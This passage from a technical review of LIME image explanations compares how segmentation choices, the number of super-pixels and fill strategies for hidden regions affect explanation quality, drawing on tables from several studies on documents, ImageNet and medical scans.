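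Rashid and colleagues see a more general weakness in LIME and Explain Any Concept, which both segment the image once, before querying the classifier. If that segmentation misses a relevant detail, no later step can recover it.

### Text boxes on scanned documents

A scanned invoice has few objects for SAM to find. Most of the page is white, and the important information is in the position and content of the text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff and colleagues therefore build regions from the page layout.

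They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories such as letters, emails and invoices. They then explained its predictions for test pages from the invoice, budget and form categories. These pages look alike, with tables and aligned blocks of text, and the network often confuses them.

Their main alternative to quickshift and SLIC uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in an image. OCR returns a box around each piece of text, and each box becomes a region. A second alternative is a 4 by 4 grid of rectangles. They also combined the two, keeping the text boxes whole and dividing the rest of the page with grids of different sizes.

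Consistency below is the average Spearman rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means an identical order.

| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| OCR boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Boxes, rest as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
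| Boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The OCR boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores and nearly the best R². (The paper's text gives the 4×4 grid a deletion score of 0.389, but its table has 0.126.)

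If an explanation ranked the regions at random, the insertion and deletion tests would both show the classifier random sets of regions, and their scores would be equal on average. Quickshift's scores of 0.080 and 0.073 are almost equal, so its rankings were hardly better than chance. Its deletion score looks good only because the network loses confidence when almost any part of the page turns black. For the OCR boxes, the two scores differ by 0.73, the largest difference in the table.

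But some of that gap may come from how the blank paper is handled. Adding the rest of the page to the same boxes as one more region lowers insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raises deletion from 0.031 to 0.359. This is worse than a random order. One likely reason is that the boxes-only version never hides the paper between the boxes. Its insertion test would then start from a white page with black bars, which is much closer to a real document than the black sheet the other versions start from. A single region that covers most of the page may also distort both tests, because it appears or disappears in one step.

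The low R² values are also a concern. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to judgments of whether images are authentic, warns that coefficients don't count as explanations if the surrogate fits the model poorly. The surrogate accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the network's scores with SLIC, and less than three fifths with the OCR boxes.

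### Meaning or number of regions

Telnoff and colleagues argue that their regions are more consistent partly because they match the document's structure and partly because there are fewer of them. Their table supports the second reason much more strongly.

The 4×4 grid is the most consistent segmentation, at 0.975. Its 16 rectangles ignore the content of the page, yet it beats the OCR boxes (0.933), which follow the text. When the text boxes stay whole and only the grid around them gets finer, consistency falls step by step from 0.875 to 0.615. The segmentations with the three finest grids score below SLIC (0.792), although they still contain every text box. Telnoff and colleagues' plots for individual pages also show consistency declining as the number of regions grows. Every extra region adds a coefficient to estimate from the same masked images, so we would expect this decline even if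 the borders were meaningless.

Separating the two effects would require comparing OCR boxes with SLIC regions or grid cells at the same number of regions per page, which Telnoff and colleagues didn't do. Knab and colleagues did match the number of regions, on photographs, and the stability of the coefficients barely changed. The two studies used different kinds of images and measured stability differently, but together they suggest that consistency depends mostly on the number of regions.

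R² is harder to interpret. It is 0.508 for the 4×4 grid and 0.557 for the OCR boxes, a small difference compared with the variation between pages. As the added grid gets finer, R² drops to 0.244 and then rises to 0.285. The rise may only reflect overfitting, because the surrogate has no complexity penalty here and extra coefficients can fit random noise. Fitting 300 coefficients to 1,000 random scores would give an R² of about 0.3 on those same scores. Unless Telnoff and colleagues measured R² on masked images not used in the fit, the values for segmentations with many regions are probably too high, and quickshift's 0.389 could be one of them.

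### Finding the identification codes

Many documents in RVL-CDIP have an identification code printed on the page, and the codes differ by category, so a network can learn to recognise the code and ignore the rest of the page. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the codes affect between 25% and 50% of predictions, that covering them substantially reduces accuracy, and that standard LIME failed to reveal that networks were using them. The codes are a useful test for explanation methods because we know from other evidence that networks trained on this collection rely on them.

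Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With OCR boxes, the identification code had the highest coefficient on 15 of them. When LIME used SLIC on the same 15 pages, the code was among the top five regions on only 5. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71st, so someone looking at the usual five highlighted regions would have missed it.

They explain this by the size of SLIC's regions, which merge the small code with the surrounding background and dilute its contribution. But if the code can rank 71st, SLIC must have cut that page into at least 71 regions, which is not especially coarse. Merging the code with blank paper also shouldn't reduce its coefficient much, because hiding the merged region still hides the code, and the score should fall by about as much as if the code were hidden alone.

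Splitting the code seems a more likely cause. If SLIC divides it among three regions, hiding one of them leaves most of the characters readable, so each region gets only part of the weight. In one of the two example pages that Telnoff and colleagues print, SLIC does spread the code over several regions, but the code still gets noticeable weight, apparently because the network depends on it so heavily. Random error is another possible cause. With dozens of small coefficients, a slightly different set of masks can move a region up or down the ranking by many places.

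The comparison is also one-sided, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages on which OCR boxes had ranked the code first and don't report whether SLIC ranked it first on any of the other 45. And they don't report covering only the code on these 15 pages to see how far the score fell, which would have confirmed that the network used it there. Still, 15 out of 60 is 25%, which agrees with the lower end of the earlier estimate.

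The finding shows a benefit of meaningful borders that the consistency scores don't measure. A 4×4 grid gives very stable rankings, but each cell covers a sixteenth of the page. If the top right cell has the highest coefficient, the cause could be the code, the date or the letterhead. If a box containing only the code has the highest coefficient, the analyst knows what to investigate.

### Whether the network uses the same regions

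People divide a photograph into objects such as dogs, guitars and sofas, but a network may rely on a feature, such as the texture of fur, that crosses object borders or fills only a small part of one object. In *Reasoning with trees*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) object that LIME's explanations are intuitive but may deviate from the model's reasoning. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may also produce explanations that users find intuitive but that don't reflect how the model works. Rashid and colleagues add that a network may classify an object by partial details or weak correlations.

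Highlighting a whole object can hide which of its features mattered, as in an example from Knab and colleagues. For an image of a cross between a horse and a zebra, EfficientNetB4 gave its highest score, 0.17, to "zebra". The top-level explanation highlights the whole animal, which would explain "horse" equally well. Only the second level picks out the striped areas, which suggests why the network predicted "zebra".

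Part of the reply is that the coefficients come from the classifier's scores, not from SAM. If a network relied on the sofa rather than the dog, hiding the dog would barely change the score, and the dog would get a low coefficient however neat its outline. Object regions can also reveal the influence of a background. When Knab and colleagues explained a prediction of "land mammal" by CLIP, a network that matches images with text, the two highlighted regions were a deer and the mountain behind it. There is also no more reason to expect colour-based regions to match the network's own units, since the methods that produce them don't use the network either. On this view, badly placed borders make an explanation less precise but not false.

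This reply works well for large objects and backgrounds, but less well for small details. DSEG-LIME discards every proposal under 500 pixels and assigns its pixels to a neighbouring region, unless a larger proposal already covers them. This could remove a watermark or an identification code. If a watermark lies on the dog, its effect goes into the dog's coefficient, and the explanation highlights the dog. Going down the tree won't reveal the watermark, because the tree no longer contains it. The descent also follows only the regions with the highest coefficients, and it stops where SAM has proposed no parts. In one example, SAM proposes no parts for a banana, so both levels give the same explanation.

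The classifier can also help draw the regions. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues build trees of regions from the network itself, and their software offers both human-centred and model-centred versions. Rashid and colleagues first merge neighbouring pixels into a tree, joining areas that are similar in colour and compact in shape. Then they start from the whole image and repeatedly split the region that contributes most to the classifier's score, until they have used up a fixed number of classifier runs. The possible borders come from the image, but the classifier's scores determine which parts are divided more finely.

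Rashid and colleagues tested their method where the right answer is known by replacing the network with a simple formula that returns the visible share of an object's pixels. On 574 images, their tree found the object better than a method that repeatedly halves rectangles, given the same number of runs. This shows that the method can find an object when the score depends on exactly that object, but the test doesn't measure how often real networks depend on whole objects.

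DSEG-LIME users can easily check an explanation against one made with a plain grid. Suppose the dog has the highest coefficient among the object regions, but in the grid the highest coefficient belongs to a single square at the dog's feet. The user then has a reason to look more closely at that square, which may contain a watermark that SAM included in the dog region.

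## How many super-pixels to use

With every segmentation method, the user must choose the number of regions d, either directly, as with SLIC or a grid, or through a setting such as quickshift's kernel size. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a bird's head 30 pixels across fills less than a third of a square in a 4×4 grid, so the head shares its coefficient with a lot of background. In a 14×14 grid, the same head could occupy about four squares with little background. But the surrogate then has 196 coefficients instead of 16, and hiding any one square may change the score too little to measure.

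### Counting the unknowns

With 49 regions, the surrogate has 50 unknowns, one coefficient per region plus the intercept. Each masked image supplies one equation.

With 50 masked images there are as many equations as unknowns, and almost always exactly one solution. That solution reproduces all 50 scores, giving an R² of 1, even though the classifier isn't linear. Because there are no extra equations, the classifier's deviations from linearity go into the coefficients, where small deviations can cause large errors. The deviations begin to cancel out with 400 masked images, which give eight equations per unknown; 4,000 give 80.

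Regression theory gives a rough size for the error. If a fair coin decides whether each region is visible and all masked images have equal weight, the typical error of one coefficient is

error ≈ 2σ / √(n − d − 1)

where σ is the typical gap between the classifier's scores and the best possible linear model. For σ = 0.1 and d = 49, the error is about 0.011 with 400 masked images and 0.003 with 4,000. With 50 the divisor is zero, and the error has no limit.

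The size of the coefficients also matters. Suppose a dog fills a quarter of the image and adds 0.4 to the score, split evenly among its regions. With LIME's default of 1,000 masked images and the same σ, the formula gives:

| Regions in the image | Regions on the dog | Coefficient of each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
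| 900 | 225 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

With 256 regions, each coefficient on the dog is smaller than its error, so a patch of lawn can easily rank above a patch of dog. The ranking becomes unreliable mainly because the coefficients shrink, since the error hardly grows until the number of regions, d, gets close to the number of masked images, n. Real objects don't divide as evenly as the dog in this example, though. Halving the width of the regions quadruples their number and cuts each coefficient to a quarter, so keeping the same precision relative to the coefficient takes about 16 times as many masked images.

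Telnoff and colleagues found that consistency on scanned documents fell as the grid around the text boxes got finer. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports the same pattern for RISE, which hides squares of a grid. Grids with fewer than six squares per side gave stable but coarse maps. With more than twelve per side, the maps were noisy unless RISE used over 10,000 masked images.

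### When masked images all score near zero

Small regions cause another problem with simple fills. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) divided images into 10 to 500 regions, hid random sets of them, and measured how well the classifier still recognised the original class. When the fill was a flat colour or a piece of another photograph, the classifier recognised the class better with a few large holes than with many small ones covering the same area. With fills that continue the surrounding picture, small holes were easier to repair and the trend reversed.

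A fine segmentation with a plain fill can push the scores of most masked images towards zero, and the surrogate can learn very little from scores that hardly vary. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found that LIME's greyed-out images often scored near zero whichever regions were hidden, and that the resulting maps looked random. They ran LIME five times on each of 1,000 photographs with 50 regions and again with 150, using 500 masked images each time. The runs agreed better with generated fills than with grey, and by one measure this advantage was about three times as large with 150 regions as with 50.

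The near-zero scores are probably a bigger cause of the random-looking maps than the number of masks. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute the maps partly to 500 masks being a tiny share of all possible masks, but with 50 regions, 500 masks still give about ten scores per unknown.

Using more masked images can't remove every effect of region size. Agarwal and Nguyen also tested a method that slides a grey patch across the image and records how much the score drops at each position. This method uses no random masks or regression, yet patches between 5 and 53 pixels wide gave different maps. A small patch may cover an eye and a large one the whole face, and a classifier can respond quite differently to the two.

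### A test with 49 regions

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compares over 300 combinations of segmentation, masks, number of masked images, formula and network. It explains the top predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, for 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class. The regions were either a 7×7 grid or SLIC segments with a target of 49. Since the number of regions, d, stayed about the same, the study shows the effect of changing only the number of masked images, n.

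They compared five formulas for turning the scores into a value for each region:

- RISE takes the average score of the masked images in which the region is visible.
- PDA (prediction difference analysis) subtracts the average score with the region hidden from the original score.
- LIME here means a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares.
- SHAP fits the same model but weights the masked images so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.
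- CIU (contextual importance and utility) uses the highest and lowest scores instead of averages. Pihlgren and Främling tried it only with masks that hide one region, or show one region, at a time.

They measure quality by the symmetric relevance gain, which Blücher and colleagues introduced. To compute it, they remove pixels from the image twice, first starting with the least important and then with the most important, and subtract the second run's average score from the first's. For example, if removing the least important pixels first gives scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.56. If removing the most important first gives 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.24, and the gain is 0.32, or 32%. A random order has an expected gain of zero, and the theoretical maximum is 100%.

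This measure subtracts deletion from insertion, using the same fill for both. Blücher and colleagues combined the two because each depends heavily on the fill. If the classifier loses confidence as soon as anything is missing, even a random order does well on deletion, and a good explanation has little room to do better. Insertion has the opposite problem. Blücher and colleagues ranked a set of explanation methods under 40 combinations of fill, number of regions and network, and got 17 different rankings from deletion alone, 23 from insertion alone and 7 from the difference.

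These results from Pihlgren and Främling are percentages averaged over both segmentations and all three networks. The larger sample has 4,000 masked images for AlexNet and VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

| Masks | Masked images | LIME | RISE | PDA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one region at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Show one region at a time | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
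| Random | 50 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Random | 400 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 24.0 |
| Nearly full or nearly empty | 400 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 17.3 |
| Nearly full or nearly empty | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 18.8 |

The linear fit does badly with 50 random masks, as expected from the number of unknowns it has to solve for together. RISE estimates each region separately by averaging the scores of the images in which it is visible, about 25 of the 50, which gives a crude but usable estimate. SHAP's identical 6.8 is also expected, because weighting the images makes no difference when a fit reproduces every score exactly.

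With 400 masked images, the linear fit does better than RISE, 24.1 to 22.9. If the dog's face happens to be visible in most of the images that show a certain patch of grass, RISE attributes some of the face's effect to the grass. The linear fit can separate the two because it estimates their contributions together. With thousands of masks, such coincidences average out and the two methods perform almost equally well.

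Increasing the number of masked images from 400 to thousands requires at least ten times as many classifier runs and improves the linear fit by only 1.7 points. By this measure, a few hundred masked images seem to be enough for about 50 regions.

With only 50 runs, hiding one region at a time is much safer for a linear fit than using random masks. Each coefficient is then the original score minus the score with that region hidden. With more runs, random masks are clearly better. The last two rows of the table use masks that hide or show a single region, then two, and so on, which is close to the usual way of choosing masks for SHAP. With 49 regions, even 8,000 such masks only get up to hiding or showing three at a time, and random masks work better for every formula, including SHAP.

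Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula matters little compared with the other choices. That is true on average, but the gap of 9.2 points between RISE and the linear fit at 50 random masks is larger than any difference they found between segmentations. Averaged over the whole study, RISE has a small lead over LIME, 17.3 to 16.5, but LIME is slightly ahead if the results at 50 random masks are excluded.

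### Soft borders and per-pixel values

SLIC beat the grid with every formula. With the linear fit, which uses one value per region, SLIC scored 17.4 and the grid scored 15.0. Both used about the same number of regions, so this is fairly good evidence that it helps to have region borders that follow the image.

All the masks in this study had soft borders. RISE makes them by drawing a small grid of zeros and ones and stretching it to the size of the image, which creates intermediate values where a 0 meets a 1. This doesn't work for SLIC's irregular regions, so Pihlgren and Främling draw the mask at full size and blur it with a Gaussian filter of width 10 pixels. If the mask hides a single 32-pixel square, the pixel at its centre moves about 79% of the way to the fill colour, a pixel halfway along an edge about 45%, and one at a corner 25%. On the grid, blurring and stretching gave nearly the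 same results.

The soft mask also lets each pixel have its own value:

value of pixel p = Σₛ Mₛ(p) · wₛ / Σₛ Mₛ(p)

where wₛ is the coefficient of region s and Mₛ(p) is how strongly pixel p fades when the mask hides region s. A pixel on the border between regions with coefficients of 0.20 and 0.04 gets about 0.12. At the centre of a grid square, roughly four fifths of the value comes from the square's own coefficient and the rest from its neighbours. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) gives the intuition behind RISE's soft masks: importance is a matter of degree, and pixels close to an important pixel are often important too.

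Per-pixel values raised the linear fit's score from 15.0 to 16.8 on the blurred grid and from 17.4 to 18.2 with SLIC. They helped every other formula too. But the map looks more detailed than what LIME measured, because it still comes from the same 49 coefficients and the formula only blurs it.

The higher score may also come from how the test works. Each step removes a ninth of the image, or about five and a half of the 49 regions, so it often removes only part of a region. If all pixels in that region have the same value, there is no good basis for deciding which part to remove first, but with per-pixel values the test starts on the side nearest to other important regions. In an earlier version of the paper, *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024), Pihlgren and Främling concede that the gain may be an advantage in the calculation that users wouldn't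 notice. They also suggest that SLIC gains less than the grid because SLIC's borders are already better.

The study's version of LIME also differs from the one most people run in that it has no locality weights, doesn't penalize large coefficients, and doesn't select K regions. The default software's ridge regression should restrain the coefficients when there are few masks, so the collapse at 50 would probably be milder. Soft masks also leave part of every hidden region visible, so a coefficient measures the effect of fading out the middle of a region more than the effect of removing the whole region.

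These results also all depend on one automatic score, symmetric relevance gain. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to the settings of such tests can greatly change their outcome. Pihlgren and Främling acknowledge that nobody knows whether a higher score makes an explanation more useful to people.

### Using more than one segmentation

A method can avoid relying on a single set of borders by changing them from mask to mask. The original RISE does this by stretching its small grid to slightly more than the size of the image and cutting out a window at a random position, as *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes. For a 7×7 grid on a 224 by 224 image, the borders move by up to 32 pixels in each direction. Two pixels that share a square in one mask may be in different squares in the next, so RISE can distinguish them.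 Pihlgren and Främling left these shifts out because a linear surrogate needs the same regions in every mask.

Sakowicz replaces the squares with irregular cells. The program scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest one, which produces a pattern called a Voronoi mesh. It combines the results from many such meshes into one explanation. On the ImageNet validation images, this improved insertion and deletion scores modestly but consistently. Scores on a test of whether the map's peak falls on the object improved only when the cells were large, which is when badly placed borders do the most harm.

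*MFPP* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) combines regions of different sizes. It runs SLIC five times, requesting 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 regions, then draws random masks from each segmentation and averages the scores as RISE does. The large regions can cover a whole object, and the small ones can pick out its parts.

The explanations were scored by how often their most important pixel fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Always choosing the centre of the image already scores 69.6% on the Pascal VOC test images.

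| Method | Masked images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 4,000 (VGG-16) or 8,000 (ResNet-50) | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Five scales | 4,000 | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| Five scales | 20,000 | 87.0 | 89.1 |

On VGG-16, five scales did no better than RISE, which uses one shifted grid, when both had 4,000 masked images. On ResNet-50, five scales did better than RISE with half as many masked images. But on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the ResNet-50 results with 4,000 masked images were practically equal, at 54.5% for five scales and 54.4% for RISE. The full version, with 20,000 masked images, beat RISE in all four comparisons, but by less than three points and with far more classifier runs.

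Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the first few segmentation scales and fell when there were too many. When they used a single scale and varied it between 50 and 2,000 regions, very coarse and very fine segmentations both did worse than those in between.

A LIME user could get something similar by running LIME on each of several segmentations and averaging the coefficients at each pixel. But small regions usually get small coefficients, so the coarse segmentations would dominate the average unless the user rescaled the maps first.

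Another option is to start with a few large regions and divide only those that matter. Splitting one square of a 4×4 grid into four gives 19 regions, while splitting all of them gives 64. The tree method of Rashid and colleagues works this way. However, a large region with a low score may contain an important detail, which the method then never examines. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) reduces this risk with the MULTEX algorithm, which starts with large random regions, refines them step by step, and repeats the search from other random starting regions. A detail that one set of borders splits or hides may be in a single region in the next, and the combined map becomes smoother with each repetition.

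## Replacing the super-pixels that are switched off

LIME can't remove a super-pixel from an image, because a convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels. Switching a super-pixel off therefore always means replacing it with something else. In text, by contrast, a program can delete a word, because text classifiers usually accept inputs of different lengths, as Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*.

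A coefficient therefore compares a region with its fill. If a red ball has a coefficient of 0.2 with a black fill, then swapping the ball for a black patch of the same shape lowers the score by about 0.2. With a green fill, or with grass painted over the ball, the coefficient may be quite different. Each coefficient is correct for its own fill, but most readers want to know what the score would be if the ball weren't there.

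A fill can give a misleading measure of how much the classifier's score depends on the hidden region, either because it leaves some of the region's information in the image or because it makes the image so strange that the score changes for unrelated reasons.

### The region's own mean colour

LIME's default fill, each region's own mean colour, often leaves information behind. Sokol and Flach give the example of a photograph that a network classifies as "Eskimo dog" with a score of 83%. When they covered every region but one, the score fell to 9% with black as the fill, but only to 77% with the mean colours.

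Replacing a super-pixel with its mean color often changes the image very little, because many regions are nearly uniform. If the blue values in a patch of sky run from 200 to 210, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the mean is about 205 and no pixel changes by more than about 5. The network receives almost the same image whether the patch is on or off, so the coefficient is close to zero even if the network relies heavily on the sky. Out-of-focus backgrounds in portraits have the same problem.

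The other reason is that hiding two neighbouring patches doesn't remove the edge between them. Segmentation algorithms tend to place borders along the edges of objects, so the patches on either side get different colours and the dog's outline stays visible.

Sokol and Flach then tested fills on 100 ImageNet photographs. They used SLIC to split each photograph into between 5 and 40 regions, then hid increasing numbers of regions, with 20 random selections at each step. The fills were black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each region, and the region's mean colour. For each masked image, they took the squared difference between Inception v3's score for the original top class and its score for that class on the whole photograph.

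The fixed and random colours all gave similar results. The mean colour changed the score less than any of them, and the gap widened as the regions got smaller, because small regions are more uniform. Sokol and Flach conclude that LIME users should avoid the mean colour.

The experiment is good evidence that the mean colour hides too little. It is weaker evidence for the alternatives, because a fill does well on this measure if it lowers the score for any reason, including by making the network useless.

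### One fixed colour

Agarwal and Nguyen show what can go wrong when a fixed colour replaces the super-pixels. A ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a freight car a score of 0.832 for the correct class. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the score to 0.391, but greying out parts of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The irregular grey holes probably disrupted the network's prediction, since the background is unlikely to be better evidence of a freight car than the car itself.

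Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of error missingness bias. They painted 16 by 16 squares black in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. With half of each image black, the predictions clustered in a few unrelated classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares does look a bit like.

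The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least important squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most new predictions had little to do with the picture. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or random noise gave similar results. Very large squares reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and SLIC super-pixels caused it too.

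The same thing happens to the images that LIME scores. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with a grey fill on 200 photographs, making 500 masked images from each. The network put 20.5% of these 100,000 images into three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the predictions were spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, these three would get 0.3%.

A large patch probably disrupts the classifier more than a small one, and a black patch stands out more against a bright sky than against a dark coat. The coefficients therefore partly measure how disruptive each patch is. If every patch were equally disruptive, all the coefficients would rise by the same amount and their ranking would stay the same.

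Jain and colleagues tested how much the choice of colour matters by running LIME with eight fills, made by turning red, green and blue fully on or off. For the ResNet-50, the top regions under two different colours agreed hardly better than random selections. Sokol and Flach found that fixed colours behave alike, but they measured only how far the score moved on average. The two findings need not conflict, because two colours can lower the score equally while LIME ranks different regions first.

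Some of the disagreement may also be sampling error, since Jain and colleagues estimated 196 coefficients, one per square, from 1,000 masked images. Comparing two runs with the same colour would show how much of the disagreement comes from the colour.

They also blacked out the top-ranked squares and counted how many predictions stayed the same. The ResNet-50's own LIME explanations did no better than explanations of a different network or random rankings. This may only reflect the usual weakness of deletion tests, since black squares changed this network's predictions wherever they were placed.

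When the ResNet was retrained with half the squares blacked out, its own explanations did come out ahead. But retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different network, which may not use the same features as the one the user wanted to explain.

### Networks that can skip a region

A vision transformer can process an incomplete image. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can drop the hidden patches without replacing them. If a hidden super-pixel covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, which removes slightly more of the image than the mask requires.

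ViT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50, often kept its original prediction when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME also did much better with ViT-S. Removing the regions LIME ranked highest changed more predictions than removing the top regions from any other explanation, while removing regions ranked at random had little effect. Retraining ViT-S with missing patches hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that dropping patches didn't disturb it much even before retraining.

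Dropping the patches accounts for only part of this improvement, since black squares also affected ViT-S much less than they affected ResNet-50. Dropping patches requires access to the inside of the network, so someone who can only submit images and read the scores can't do it.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2022) proposes a similar method for convolutional networks, called layer masking. It applies the mask to the network's intermediate results as well, so that the network processes only the visible part of the image. The paper reports that this works much better for LIME than black or grey fills. It also warns that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird.

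Transformers can still misclassify medical images when parts are blacked out. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on whole images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the frequencies are the same. On one of their three image collections, the divergence was 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with patches in the dataset's average colour. Changing the transformer to ignore hidden patches reduced it only to 0.150.

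Their own method, MCal, reduced it to 0.009. It keeps the black patches and corrects the network's raw outputs z, replacing them with

Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of numbers, one per class. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the whole image. This is much cheaper than retraining and needs only the raw outputs, although retraining still gave the best result on the brain scans.

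I have some doubts about that goal. If the mask covers the tumour, MCal still treats "tumor" as the right answer, but a doctor who saw only the rest of the scan could reasonably say "healthy". So a good classifier should shift somewhat towards "healthy". This can't account for the whole shift, because Sridhar and colleagues still found it when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely. Also, an explanation made with MCal describes the corrected classifier, and the user may be running the original one.

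### Blur, noise and pieces of other photographs

Agarwal and Nguyen compared several fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced the whole bird with each fill and checked how often Inception-v3 still predicted the right species.

| Fill | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

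Blurring clearly leaves too much information in the image. On another 2,000 photographs, the correct class still had an average score of 0.32 after the entire image was blurred, compared with 0.001 for guessing. Jain and colleagues found that blur causes less missingness bias than a fixed colour, but they could often still tell by eye what a fully blurred picture showed. A blurred region is closer to the network's usual input partly because it keeps so much of the original content.

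Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but that doesn't make it the best fill. A realistic background removes the bird at least as thoroughly, so the extra drop with noise probably comes from disturbing the network. Even with an ideal fill, accuracy might stay above chance, because a network can sometimes guess the species from its habitat.

*IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, describes a gentler kind of noise in which each replacement pixel is drawn at random from the image's own pixel values. This preserves the overall mix of brightness and looks more natural than black or blur in tissue images, but it can still leave visible artifacts.

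Another option is to cover a region with a piece of another photograph. Guidotti, Monreale and Cariaggi (2019) tested this in *Investigating Neighborhood Generation Methods for Explanations of Obscure Image Classifiers*. They objected that LIME only suppresses information in images, whereas in a table of customers it would replace an age of 24 with another plausible age, such as 36. They cut images into an 8×8 grid to make the pieces interchangeable, and tried four fills: a plain colour, pieces of random photographs, pieces of similar photographs, and an even mix of random and similar pieces.

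They explained predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and marked the relevant object in each by hand. Precision is the share of the top-ranked regions that lie completely inside the marked area.

| Regions shown | Original LIME | Grid, plain colour | Grid, random pieces | Grid, similar pieces | Grid, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.477 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
| 20 | 0.406 | 0.436 | 0.416 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
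| 30 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.396 |

Replacing super-pixels with pieces of other photographs worked no better than using a plain colour, and with ten regions it worked worse. One likely reason is that these pieces bring their own content. If a dog's face covers a bicycle's wheel, the score may fall because of the dog as well as the missing wheel.

Guidotti and colleagues conclude that similar pieces are worse than random ones, because replacing a wheel with another wheel barely changes the prediction. The reasoning is sound, but the table doesn't support the conclusion, since the two columns never differ by more than 0.004. The test may also have been unfair, because they grouped the photographs after shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels. At that size, "similar" mostly means a similar layout of colours, so a bicycle could easily get pieces of other objects.

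### Painting in a plausible background

An inpainter is a neural network trained to fill holes in pictures with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G replaces LIME's grey fill with an inpainter called DeepFill-v1. For every mask, it receives the image and the mask and fills all the hidden regions at once.

The comparison of the two methods used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, which mostly show single objects, and 2,000 from Places365, which show scenes. The localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the strongest regions poorly matches the true box around the object. Lower values are better in every row.

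| Test | LIME, grey fill | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Deletion, Places365 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |

The deletion results are more convincing than the localisation results. The deletion test sets removed pixels to zero, which is much closer to plain LIME's grey fill than to generated content, so it shouldn't favour LIME-G. The localisation gain is small, and the two methods were about equal on a third measure, the saliency metric.

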